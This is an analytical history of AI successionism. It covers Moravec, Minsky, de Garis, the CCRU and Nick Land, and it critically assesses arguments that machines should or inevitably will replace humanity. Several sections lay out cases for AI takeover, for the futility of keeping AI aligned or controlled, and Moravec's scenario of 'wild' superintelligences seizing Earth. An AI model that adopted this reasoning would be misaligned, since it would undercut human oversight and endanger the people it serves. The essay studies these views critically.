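# The revival of AI successionism since the 2010s and its roots in the 1990s

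## What successionism claims and how it was argued in the 1990s

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity, either in control of the future or altogether. The name is recent and comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, but roboticists and computer scientists were arguing for versions of the view by the end of the 1980s. In the 1990s, a circle of theorists at the University of Warwick reached a similar view through very different reasoning. Since the 2010s, more philosophers, technology founders and AI researchers have defended it.

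Writers disagree about which claims define successionism. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, applies the term to ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable rather than catastrophic. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a fuller definition from the journalist Sigal Samuel. On this definition, successionists think that AI is our rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution, that it could become our moral superior, and that it is therefore wrong to hold it down or even to align it. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend.) The fuller definition conflates a conclusion with several separate reasons for it. People can accept the conclusion for one of those reasons while rejecting the others, as people did in the 1990s.

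### Neighbouring views

A person can predict that machines will replace people without being a successionist. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the prospect seriously, but it made him anxious. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

Successionists are content for other minds to inherit the future, but some people want to merge with machines so that they can be there themselves. Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial neural networks, called these people "Cyborgs". He explained in *The Artilect War* in 2008 that Cyborgs mean to add components to their own brains until they become the superior machines. Torres thinks distinguishing them from successionists does harm, because many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still want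 "posthumans" to take over from the biological species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. This is a fair complaint on behalf of anyone who would rather stay biological, since either path could end with no biological humans left. But the reasons differ, because someone who hopes to upload their mind to a computer is counting on personal survival and doesn't need to believe that a stranger's mind would do just as well.

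Giving AIs moral standing also does not imply that they should replace us. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its interests count morally for its own sake, as a dog's do on most views. Someone who thinks a future AI will be a moral patient may conclude that we must not make it suffer, or that it should have rights, and still want humans to go on living and governing themselves. An argument for replacement needs a further premise, for instance that the AI's interests outweigh ours or that the world has no room for both.

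### Control and experience

Succession can mean two things. In control succession, AIs rather than humans decide the course of the future, whether or not humans survive. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of one of the big AI companies who told her he could see no future for humanity after superintelligence except permanent rule by an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. The people in his scenario go on living, perhaps comfortably, but no longer decide anything that matters. He is at the edge of the view, among those who accept succession without recommending it. Active support for such an arrangement is now called "AI handoverism", which Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful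 AI with the last word on our species' direction.

In experiential succession, AIs replace humans as the beings whose experiences give the world its value. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a future in the book *Mind Children* (1988). Organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's* *Mind Children* includes a passage about a "postbiological" world in which humans' own artificial progeny have usurped them, and another in which Moravec expects machine awareness to grow into a consciousness comparable with ours. The second passage matters as much as the first because, if machines took all the power without becoming conscious, nobody would be left to feel anything.

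### The offspring argument

Three computer scientists made most of the case for successionism in the 1990s. Moravec helped establish the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, after spending a decade teaching a robot to cross a room. Marvin Minsky of MIT was one of the founders of AI as a field. De Garis ran a "brain builder" group at a laboratory in Kyoto, and had asked in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) whether humans or machines were to be the dominant species on the planet. Each used more than one argument, and the arguments are easier to judge separately.

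Moravec's best-known argument treats intelligent machines as our children. He states it most plainly in the book *Robot* (1998), which he summarised in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*. He argues that because we build these machines in our image and likeness, they are our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Parents do not think it a disaster when their children surpass and outlive them. Like biological children, the machines are humanity's best hope of a long-term future. In his view, we should therefore give them every advantage and bow out once we have nothing more to contribute.

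The science-fiction writer Charles Platt pressed Moravec on this in *Superhumanism*, an article for *Wired* in October 1995. When Platt spoke of humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. Moravec also had a practical reason for wanting such successors. He argued that the climate may shift, the sun may become unstable, or a large comet may hit the Earth, and that sooner or later something will happen that beings like us cannot deal with. Minds that had changed themselves in the most fundamental way, he thought, might survive it.

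The argument depends nearly entirely on comparing machines to children, and the comparison is weak. Ordinary children replace their parents one family at a time and belong to the same species, with the same sort of body and much the same range of feelings. A generation that left only robots behind would end the species that every earlier generation had continued. Moravec could answer that what we pass on is culture and character, but his own forecasts make that answer hard to rely on. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected machines far from Earth to redesign themselves continually. He thought the laws humans had built into them would lose their importance, and even their deepest principles would evolve by Darwinian selection. He did expect the machines to stay mostly decent, because an immortal being benefits from a reputation for decency. That may be so, but any immortal trader would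 have the same incentive, so it doesn't show that the machines would inherit their character from us.

### The next-stage argument

*Mind Children* presents machine minds as a continuation of the process that produced us. Humans inherit through both genes and culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes do, and its pace has increased since the invention of movable type. It has so far needed human bodies to keep it going, but Moravec argues that this will end once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture will then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He called this a "genetic takeover", after which our DNA would no longer have a role.

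*The Age of Robots* bases an engineering timetable on the history. Moravec expected robots with the brainpower of a reptile in the first decade of the twenty-first century, of a mammal in the second and of a primate in the third, and human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. The parallel with animal evolution was partly a research method of adding abilities to robots in roughly the order in which animals evolved them.

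These claims are predictions, and successionism also needs an argument that the predicted outcome is good. *Mind Children* comes closest to giving one near its end, where Moravec borrows Richard Dawkins's image of natural selection as a blind watchmaker. Moravec argues that evolution has given us partial sight, and that we should use it to nudge the watchmaker's hand towards better vision still. He was blunter with Platt, asking whether anyone really wants "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He thought our successors would have far more interesting stories.

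De Garis (1990) raised a stronger moral premise in *The 21st. Century Artilect*. He imagined that the world had agreed to ban machines of superhuman intelligence, and asked whether the ban should last for ever. He also asked whether one could argue that humanity has a "moral duty" to begin the next major phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. He left this as a question and imagined political parties forming around the answers. He called those who would let the machines evolve freely "Cosmists", and those who want humans to remain dominant on Earth "Terras", later "Terrans".

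The supposed duty needs defending, but it gets very little defence. Evolution has produced tapeworms as well as minds, and coming later is no evidence of being better. A Cosmist needs an independent measure of what is better, such as greater understanding or richer experience. But anyone with such a measure can apply it to the machines directly, and the appeal to evolution then makes the argument sound grander while adding little support.

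### The inevitability argument

When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not love progress, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. He argued that every improvement in robots benefits whoever makes or buys it. People will want a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious and has their interests at heart, then a more intelligent one. Moravec thought nobody could divert this process, and compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He believed going back would be worse, since most of us would starve without modern technology. In his view, the sensible course was to catch up by changing ourselves and building robot children suited to the new conditions.

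The confidence rested on Moravec's comparison of the human retina's circuitry with computer-vision programs. He estimated that the retina performed a billion computations a second and, scaling up, that the whole brain performed ten trillion, about as many as ten thousand supercomputers of 1993. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. At that pace, a single supercomputer would match the brain in under thirty years, though Moravec allowed up to fifty.

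De Garis also thought replacement would be hard to stop, but because of rivalry between states. Military powers would argue that they had to continue in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers, and no world government was likely to exist in time to enforce a ban. He did not conclude that people should give in, and thought the danger alone was a strong reason to set up at least a skeleton world government within a generation.

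So the same forecast led one man to acceptance and the other to a political programme, which suggests that the forecast did not determine their responses. Moravec told Platt that progress is inflicted on people as natural evolution is, but also that the free market would leave them a choice. Both claims can be true only if people choose their individual purchases but not the combined result. He also put the probability of his projection at 50 percent or more, well short of certainty. Even if it were certain, people could still reasonably try to delay it, as doctors try to postpone death.

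### The substrate argument

Minsky began *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) by observing that better health care had lengthened the average life but not the maximum, which seemed to stop at around 115 years. He concluded that people who wanted to live longer would have to replace their worn-out organs and eventually their brains.

Minsky argued that a replacement brain could hold the same mind. A brain works because each of its parts has the right effects on the other parts. Most of the detail inside a part makes no difference to those effects, or brains would be too fragile to work. A copy that reproduces the important effects will therefore do what the original did, whatever it is made of. The amount of knowledge to transfer is also smaller than one might guess. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people retain no more than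 about two bits a second over any extended period. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky accused philosophers who insist that a machine must always lack some vital spark of assuming, in all their proofs, what they were meant to prove. If mind is a matter of organisation, it makes little sense to talk of humans and machines as "us" and "them".

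This is the most careful of the five arguments, but it still establishes less than succession requires. At best it shows that a machine could have a mind, which doesn't establish that any particular machine has one. Minsky dealt with that question quickly, saying that anyone who saw a computer change its approach whenever it got stuck would certainly think it conscious. Moravec made a similar argument to Platt, asking how we could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it acts conscious and says that it is. Neither remark gives evidence that the machine feels anything.

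The article also slides from machines that replace parts of a person's brain to machines that are new beings. If a patient's failing brain is replaced with artificial parts piece by piece, it is at least plausible that the patient survives, because the new brain continues the old one. Minsky then turns to "mind-children", newly designed beings that might think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year. No existing person would survive as one of these beings. The substrate argument rebuts the objection that silicon cannot think or feel, but it gives no reason to prefer the new beings to the people already here.

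### The anti-control argument

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis argued that it was naive to hope machines could be kept obedient. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was his word for an extremely intelligent machine. Such a machine will experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that succeed. But when it alters the top-level structures of its design, nothing higher remains to judge the change, except perhaps whether the result survives. People cannot check these changes either, because they are not intelligent enough to understand them. The machine's "moral circuits" are as open to change as the rest. Builders might begin with something like the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbid robots to harm humans, but they could never be sure that the laws would last.

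In present-day terms, this is an argument that alignment will not survive self-modification, and de Garis gave it as a reason for fear. Part of it is true only by definition, because he accepted that engineers would build intelligent machines that stay totally obedient but did not count them as artilects. That leaves open whether a machine can be vastly more capable than its makers and also stable in its goals.

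Moravec was more hopeful about control, at least for machines on Earth. In *The Age of Robots*, automated companies run the economy with human rights and anti-trust law built into their motives, and law-abiding companies join forces against rogue ones. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to fix a problem with the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable, and said crafting those machines and laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

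He also wrote that there should be "few qualms" about keeping even very superior thinking machines in bondage without a vote, because a designer can make a robot that enjoys the role. He held this view despite being the period's leading enthusiast for machine successors. One can object to subordinating a superior mind because it is futile, because it is dangerous, or because it wrongs that mind. De Garis argued that it was futile. None of the three writers argued that it wrongs the machine, a claim now central to successionism as Samuel defines it. De Garis came nearest in *The Artilect War*, where he asked philosophers to found an "artilect ethics" that would consider the rights of such machines, but he left the answer to them.

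### What would happen to living people

Moravec expected the human race to disappear and welcomed what would follow, but his account of how it would disappear varied from text to text. The 1993 essay starts with a long retirement for everyone, with pensions from birth funded by taxes on robot industry. Only humans can vote. People who want to exceed human limits must give up their legal status as humans and leave Earth. In space, they join a competitive ecology of minds that no law restrains. If people wait too long to leave Earth, one of these minds may eat them and use their matter and useful thoughts for its own purposes.

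In the interview with Platt, Moravec describes a company that goes bankrupt and abandons its research division in space, where it turns into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Its descendants eventually want the Earth. Moravec expected the takeover to be swift and painless, and thought the machines would afterwards re-create our whole civilisation in simulation, out of interest in their own origins. By 1998 he was writing that people might induce "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, though the future belonged to the "wild" ones. In the abstract of *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view, and he seems not to have minded much which. The phrase "a worthy successor" has since become a slogan.

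Some of Moravec's contemporaries objected strongly to his ideas. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific" in a long essay for *The New York Review of Books*.

Minsky also welcomed the future he described, but it was mostly one in which living people rebuild themselves and decide how long to live, which is closer to merging than to succession. He leans toward succession only at the end of the article, where he answers the question of whether robots will inherit the Earth with "Yes, but they will be our children." Minsky had raised the idea of very long lives with several audiences, and was amazed that at least three quarters of the people seemed to find human lives too long already. He worried that people so resigned to death might be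 dangerous, but did not say what would happen to them if everyone else went ahead.

De Garis expected artilects but was unsure whether he wanted them. They might leave for the stars and ignore us, or, if materials ran short, they might decide to remove the inferior species that consumed the most. He came to think that humans would start killing each other before any artilect existed, when Terrans attacked Cosmists, and that billions would die in the war. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) contrasts this with Moravec's account, in which machines in space would leave the Earth in peace for some time while their skills matured. When de Garis lectured, he usually asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. They tended to split about evenly, and de Garis described himself, like most of them, as "highly ambivalent".

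## The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit and its machine successors

While Moravec and de Garis were estimating when robots might overtake people, a group of philosophers and graduate students in the English Midlands called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) began to write as though the takeover had started long ago. They drew on French philosophy, science fiction, dance music and the behaviour of markets. Their best-known member, Nick Land, is the main source of accelerationism, a family of views holding that people should speed up technological and capitalist processes rather than resist them. In Land's version, these processes are assembling a machine intelligence that will have no use for humans.

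### How the group formed and broke up

*Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009), which the music journalist Simon Reynolds wrote in 1999 after visiting the group, is the fullest account from the time. The group's founder, Sadie Plant, had written a doctorate on the Situationists, a movement of revolutionary artists and theorists, and was teaching cultural studies at Birmingham. She was about to leave academia when the University of Warwick offered her a research fellowship in 1995, with the prospect of her own research centre. Many of her Birmingham students came with her. Land was already lecturing in continental philosophy at Warwick. He and Plant had been a couple for a time, and had presented a joint essay, "Cyberpositive", at a symposium on drug culture in 1992.

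In its first year the CCRU ran reading groups, lectures and seminars, and produced the journal *\*\*\*Collapse*. At its conference Virtual Futures 96, DJ sets alternated with talks by novelists, journalists and theorists. Members called their writing "theory-fiction" and performed it as much as they read it out. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, Land lay on the floor at a conference that year and recited cut-up poetry in what one listener called a "demon voice", while jungle music played behind him. When Reynolds visited, the members sat him between three cassette players. One repeated a kind of incantation, another played a prose poem about "swarmachines", and the third played a human voice with the vowels removed.

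They had a serious reason for working like this. Mark Fisher, a student member who later became a well-known cultural critic, explained it in a passage that This Cage Is Worms' *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (2013) reproduces. He wrote that academic Marxists gave papers about antagonism and then all went off to the pub. Land held that a theory that only represented the world did not deserve to be taken seriously. The method makes the CCRU hard to assess, because a reader cannot always tell which sentences are claims and which are there for effect.

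The philosophy department had expected something closer to Internet studies. One member challenged a student's doctoral research by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism. Ray Brassier, who studied at Warwick and became one of Land's editors and critics, recalled that most of the department "really hated and despised Nick", as quoted by Blaze Media. Plant resigned in March 1997, before the university had finished the paperwork for her centre. Andrew Benjamin, the department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that there was no conspiracy. He said that "officially, you would then have to say that CCRU didn't ever exist", although students met in an office down the corridor with CCRU on the door.

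The members thought the department had shut them down because their work embarrassed it. Benjamin's explanation accounts for the unit's missing legal status, but not for why nobody completed the paperwork once Land had taken over as director. The university wound the unit down instead. Land's work did not count as philosophy in the department's assessments of its publications, and he resigned from his lectureship. By 1998 he and the students had moved to an office above a Body Shop in nearby Leamington Spa.

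There the group turned to numerology and the occult. They showed Reynolds a spiral diagram that they seemed to sincerely regard as something like the secret of the universe. Plant told him that she could not go along with the number mysticism and disliked being cast as the sensible one. The students resented her for leaving. The group faded out in the early 2000s.

### Negative and positive feedback

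The CCRU's best-known ideas are older than the group. Land published "Circuitries" in 1992 and "Machinic Desire" in 1993, and gave "Meltdown" as a talk in May 1994. All three rely on a distinction taken from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns as part of its input. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room near a chosen temperature, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. Positive feedback pushes a system further in the direction it is already going. If a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again, and the loudspeaker howls within a second or so.

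Wiener valued negative feedback because it brings stability. Plant and Land preferred positive feedback, and in "Cyberpositive" they celebrated the tendency of markets to generate disorder and weaken whatever tries to control them. Reynolds quotes their declaration that "everything cyberpositive is an enemy of mankind", which they did not intend as a warning.

But positive feedback is normally short-lived. The howl of audio feedback stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches its limit, and engineers have usually treated runaway processes as faults for that reason. Land answered this in "Circuitries", which Maya B. Kronic (credited as Robin Mackay in the first edition) and Brassier reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, the collection of his work that they edited. Land distinguishes two kinds of runaway circuit. A short-range circuit, like the howl, only produces more of the same and soon ends.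 A long-range circuit survives only by changing its own design as it runs, which lets it get past limits that would have stopped it in an earlier form.

Land's examples are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, ordered patterns that persist while energy flows through them. Only Prigogine's example comes from experimental science, and it is weak because such a pattern collapses when the energy stops and does not keep redesigning itself indefinitely. Biological evolution would have been a better example, and Land used it a year later.

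### What Land took from Deleuze and Guattari

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari gave Land a way to describe societies as circuits. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), they described desire as a productive force that connects one thing to another, as an infant's mouth connects to a breast, rather than as a person's longing for something he or she lacks. They called the working connections "desiring-machines". On this view, a person is one of the things these connections produce, not the owner of his or her desires. Land concluded that if desire was never personal, it could run just as well through markets and computers.

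*Anti-Oedipus* also describes what happens to older ways of life under capitalism. Custom ties people, land and goods to fixed places and roles. Capitalism loosens these ties, for instance when peasants become wage labourers who can work in any factory. Deleuze and Guattari called this loosening "deterritorialization". But they thought capitalist societies also tie things down again, for example through the family and the nation, and called this "reterritorialization". In a passage Land quotes in "Meltdown", they asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further along with it and "accelerate the process".

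In "Machinic Desire", Land calls for "ever more uninhibited marketization" of the processes that are tearing society apart, and dismisses socialism as nostalgia for the world before capitalism. His earlier politics were different. In their introduction to the collection, Kronic and Brassier describe an essay from the winter of 1988–89 in which he looked to militant feminists to break up patriarchy and the nation-state.

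Land also discarded most of the cautions in his sources. In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Guattari repeatedly warned against breaking up established structures too fast, because the result could be suicidal. They had in mind Nazism, which they saw as a movement that would sooner destroy its own servants than stop destroying. Land complained in 1993 that such warnings teach radicals to police themselves, and that anyone can use the memory of Hitler to defend any tradition. An article in *Historical Materialism* describes his writing of the 1990s as Deleuze and Guattari "remixed to remove all traces of anti-capitalism". That description slightly understates what he kept from them, especially their hostility to nation and family.

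### Capitalism as the builder of machine intelligence

Land never sets out his account of capitalism in order, but a reader can put the steps together. Firms compete, and a firm that adopts a more productive technique makes more money, some of which pays for even better techniques. Commerce and technology therefore speed each other up. Any custom, law or border that slows trade gives somebody a chance to profit by getting round it, so one institution after another loses power. Governments try to regain control, but in "Meltdown" their efforts are paranoid and always too late.

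Wages give employers a reason to bring intelligent machines into the loop, since they can cut costs by replacing a worker with any machine that does the same job for less. Machines had already taken over much physical work, and Land expected the same pressure to reach mental work. In "Circuitries" he compares human brains to medieval villages, "cramped and parochial places to be", and predicts that thinking will leave them behind as engineering left the village. He allowed that artificial intelligence might take a few decades to surpass biological intelligence.

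He also regarded markets as a form of intelligence. A price combines in one number what many buyers and sellers know and expect. Once computers trade, set prices and run production, less and less of this calculation needs people. Land therefore believed that the whole economy was already building AI. He did not expect researchers to invent it one day in a laboratory. In the best-known sentence of "Machinic Desire", he calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that "must assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources".

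Land calls his enemy the Human Security System. The term covers everything that keeps people as they are, from the state and the family to the individual self with its psychological defences. Triple Ampersand (2025) explains it as a kind of negative feedback that always pushes towards balance. "Machinic Desire" begins with the opening of the film *Blade Runner*, in which a company examiner watches a suspect's eye to find out whether he is an artificial human. Land sides with the suspect, who shoots the examiner when asked about his mother.

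Capitalists do no better than anyone else in Land's account. He considers a billionaire trying to double a fortune one of the least personal things imaginable, and he sees human ownership of automated finance becoming a formality. A writer in Epoch Magazine notes that Land does not deny that empires, laws and firms are real, but increasingly treats them as surface effects of the runaway process.

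Taken literally, an invasion from the future means that a machine that does not yet exist is causing the events that lead to its creation, and Land gives no evidence that this can happen. On a more modest reading, what people expect of the future shapes what they do now. If investors foresee a demand for intelligent machines, they pay for the factories and research that bring such machines closer. Land gives some support to this reading when he writes that the price system introduces the future "as an abstract magnitude".

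"Meltdown" gives a timetable for the process, with thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Just after the list, Land wrote: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The first gap between thresholds is 256 years and each later gap is half as long as the one before, so if the series continues for ever, an infinite number of thresholds fit in before 2012. Kronic and Brassier give 2012 as the year in which the circuit was to reach "infinite density".

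Land attaches no events to the dates, and he seems to have calculated the intervals first and fitted history to them afterwards. A former colleague told Reynolds that in the early 1990s Land used to predict the next collapse of world markets from past cycles, which the colleague attributed to an infatuation with numbers. The timetable failed as a forecast. Perhaps Land never meant it as one, but in that case the impression of mathematical necessity it gives the essay should not count as a reason to believe the rest.

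### Hyperstition

The CCRU used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps to make itself real, and in 1999 it made the word the title of an issue of its journal *Abstract Culture*. Simon O'Sullivan, in *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, connects hyperstition with positing social and political "attractors", visions of the future that people produce and are then drawn towards.

The mechanism is a positive feedback loop that includes belief. Someone tells a story about the future. A few people find it exciting or frightening enough to act on, and their actions make it look more plausible, so others join in. Bank runs work this way. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail if it leads enough depositors to withdraw their money.

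Land was already collecting such cases in "Meltdown", where he calls Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme "strategic SF" and says that nanotechnology "begins as fictional science". Another case is the word "cyberspace", which the novelist William Gibson invented for an imaginary computer network and people soon applied to the real one. The CCRU tried to produce hyperstitions as well as study them. Its members attributed many of their theories to a Professor Barker, whom they had made up, and printed an interview with him. Land told Reynolds that they had become reluctant to call Barker imaginary, since they had learned vastly more from him than from real teachers.

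Whether such a fiction can come true through belief depends on how much people control the outcome. Depositors can cause a bank to fail by believing it will, but belief in intelligent machines can only attract money and talent, and the engineering then has to work. A bigger problem for Land is that hyperstition fits badly with the idea that a machine takeover is inevitable. The story matters only if the takeover depends on people spreading it and acting on it, and those people could refuse or tell a different story.

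### Plant's alternative

In *Zeros + Ones* (1997), Plant agrees with Land that technical change has its own momentum and that nobody is directing it. Unlike Land, she focuses on who was in charge before, and says it was men.

The book repeatedly returns to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published long notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. Babbage took the idea of using punched cards from the Jacquard loom, and Plant treats weaving, for much of history women's work, as an ancestor of computing. She follows women through typing pools, telephone exchanges and the rooms where human "computers" did calculations by hand. In her account, men used both women and machines as instruments for carrying out men's plans. As these instruments took on more of the work and formed more connections among themselves, they acquired abilities nobody had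 planned. She argues that networks then began to replace chains of command, and men started to lose control of both women and machines.

The title refers to the binary code computers run on, in which zeros are as necessary as ones. Plant associates the one with the upright, self-sufficient male, and the zero with women, whom a long tradition of philosophy and psychoanalysis had defined by what they lacked.

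Land's "Meltdown" has a trace of this too. It describes AI as "a feminized alien grasped as property", a slave that has to be cunning from the start because police are already waiting for it. In Plant's version, however, some humans gain. Humanity survives the end of male control, so her book is not successionist in the sense used here. Still, she told Reynolds that although it was painful for any community to end up on the scrapheap of history, human cultures flourish and die as species do. She had supported the coal miners' strike in the 1980s, but had since come to think that the Conservative government's policies amounted to a revolution.

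Her argument assumes that women and machines have the same interests because they had the same master, which does not follow. A machine that escapes one owner's control may soon have another owner, or may be no more use to women than it was to men. The history of the typing pool and the telephone exchange shows that women had skills the new technology needed, but the analogy cannot establish whether this gave them any power.

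### Successors without an inheritance

Land quotes Moravec's *Mind Children* in "Machinic Desire". The passage describes A. G. Cairns-Smith's theory of the origin of life, in which the first things on Earth to copy themselves were crystals in clay. Variation and selection among the crystals led them to form components of DNA, which at first depended on the crystals entirely. Later the DNA could copy itself without the crystals, and it replaced them. Moravec thought the same kind of change was beginning again, with machines replacing organisms.

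Moravec called the machines our children. Land also draws on Cairns-Smith's theory, but he drops the idea that the machines are our family. He takes the word "usurper" from Cairns-Smith and calls the machines "orphans". This is arguably the more accurate use of the theory. The crystals served as scaffolding for DNA but passed nothing on to it, so it would be odd to say that they lived on in it.

Without the offspring argument, Land's picture loses most of what softened the roboticists' version. He does not offer humanity a pension or a place in a simulated museum, and he does not expect the machines to be decent. Nor does he ask whether they will feel anything, a question that mattered to Moravec. The takeover he describes is a control succession, and he does not claim that experiential succession will follow. Like Moravec, he believes the change is inevitable. In "Circuitries", he writes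 that life is turning into something new and that we would have to be "even more stupid than we seem" to think that anyone could stop it.

Land plainly accepts the replacement of humanity and often seems to relish it, but in these essays he refuses to say that it is good. He mocks Wiener for worrying about the good and evil uses of cybernetics, and says of himself and his allies that "we no longer judge at all, we function." The argument behind this pose is that if human values are one of the ways humans protect themselves, people will naturally condemn whatever threatens humans, and their condemnation tells us little. But this would discredit approval just as much as condemnation, so it gives nobody a reason to side with the machines.

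### Brassier's and Fisher's criticisms

While the CCRU was still active, the cultural historian Judith Williamson accused its members of "inevitabilism". She argued with them in public several times, and told Reynolds that their exciting talk about flows of capital excused them from morality. She also said that "human will is not nothing", since history is full of acts of courage and altruism.

The most searching criticisms came from people who had been close to Land. In September 2010, shortly before Land's collected writings appeared, Brassier and Fisher spoke at a one-day symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths in London. The programme, which Theory Research Group (2010) posted in advance, included the question of whether accelerationism had been "merely a new cybernetic mask for neoliberalism".

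Brassier told the audience that before asking whether a politics of accelerationism was feasible, they had to "confront the internal conceptual intelligibility" of the idea (quoted in Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2*, 2021). He did not think it made sense as Land had left it. Land wants the process to intensify until it dissolves the human self, but someone has to undergo an intensity, and by the end nobody is left to do so. "Accelerate" is also an instruction, which needs someone who can follow it, but Land regards his readers' capacity to act as an illusion that the process is about to remove.

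In "Meltdown", Land recommends "a tactics without a strategy", because a strategy requires a goal and somebody who holds it. Brassier drew the political conclusion that people with no strategy will soon end up working for people who have one, so those who hoped to ally themselves with a vast impersonal force will instead serve businesses with ordinary aims.

According to Vincent Le, Brassier kept Land's idea that death undermines our habit of putting humans at the centre of things, but attached it to cosmology. The solar system will eventually end whatever anybody does, which is enough to show that the universe was not arranged around human thought. This argument does not require capitalism to have any purpose.

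Fisher admired Land more. "Land was our Nietzsche", he wrote in a passage that Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes. As a student he had told Reynolds that contradictions would never bring capitalism down, since "nothing ever died of contradictions". He later objected, in the essay that Urbanomic's *Terminator vs Avatar* excerpts, that capitalism does not behave as Land says it does. He argued that Land had kept deterritorialization but forgotten that Deleuze and Guattari paired it with its opposite. In Fisher's account, capitalist societies loosen old ties and then bring back family, nation and tradition to hold themselves together. He thought capitalism could not do without this human face and would not eventually shed it as a leftover.

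He also pointed out that large parts of the economy do not work much like markets. The CCRU had praised street markets and bottom-up trade, and had taken the idea that capitalism mixes market forces with monopoly and central control from the historian Fernand Braudel. A corporation that dominates its industry has good reason to prevent the kind of disruption Land celebrated. Fisher also saw little sign of acceleration in the culture around him, which seemed mostly to be recycling its past.

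Land can make a decent reply to Brassier, which is that the essays describe a process, and a process needs no recruits. Bacteria changed the Earth's atmosphere without a strategy, and most of the organisms alive at the time did not benefit. If Land's readers help the process along, their help is part of how it works. He wrote in "Circuitries", "Whatever we do will be what made us have to do it". This reply defends Land's forecast but not his politics. A reader who accepts it learns what is going to happen but gets no reason to want it or speed it up, which leaves Land much closer to the people who merely predict replacement.

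Land's reply to Fisher is stronger. In "Meltdown" he says that capital keeps its human characteristics only "as a symptom of underdevelopment". Fisher was describing an economy in which people still did the work and the thinking, so it had to keep them fed, loyal and reasonably sane. An economy run by machines might not have to. A writer in Spike Art Magazine argues that Land's scenario has in some sense already arrived, though as what Fisher called a "boring dystopia", with a gradual erosion of human intellect and a lack of protection for workers instead of a singularity.

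But identifiable companies profit from weak labour protection, and governments could strengthen it if they chose to. This is closer to Fisher's account of capitalism than to Land's. Land expects that the owners of an automated economy would be unable to slow it down or turn it to another purpose, whereas Fisher would expect them to do so whenever it suited them.

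## Nick Land after 2010: intelligence as its own goal

In the 1990s Land predicted that machines would replace humanity but would not say whether this was good. After 2010 he came much closer to calling it good. He argued that any mind able to take over from us would have to value intelligence for its own sake, and that we have no better guide to what is worth doing than intelligence. If he was right, the superintelligence with a pointless goal that some people fear could not exist.

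### How Land found new readers

Land had a breakdown at the end of the 1990s and reappeared in Shanghai, where he worked as a journalist and edited travel guides. In 2011 *Fanged Noumena* brought his early essays back into circulation. Kronic and Brassier wrote in their *Editors' Introduction* (2012) that philosophy had more or less forgotten him, though artists and writers still read him.

Land next found an audience on the far right. His long 2012 online essay "The Dark Enlightenment" discusses Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug and wanted states to be run as companies. Yarvin had more or less founded neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of bloggers, and The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* presents Land as its other main figure. Land argues that democratic governments keep moving resources from productive people to unproductive ones and will eventually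 ruin themselves. According to Kritik Bakis, Land looked forward to this ruin because he thought uncontrollable machine intelligence and runaway growth would follow.

In their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" (2013), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams urged the left to recover what they called its suppressed accelerationist tendency, as *A Marxist heresy?* recounts. They wanted to keep the momentum of technology but get rid of capitalism, which they thought was holding technology back. Right accelerationists, Land above all, deny that technology can keep its momentum without capitalism. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land called the distinction between the two "wholly artificial", since capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could. But governments paid for the Moon landings and the early internet, so technology can sometimes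 advance quickly without a market.

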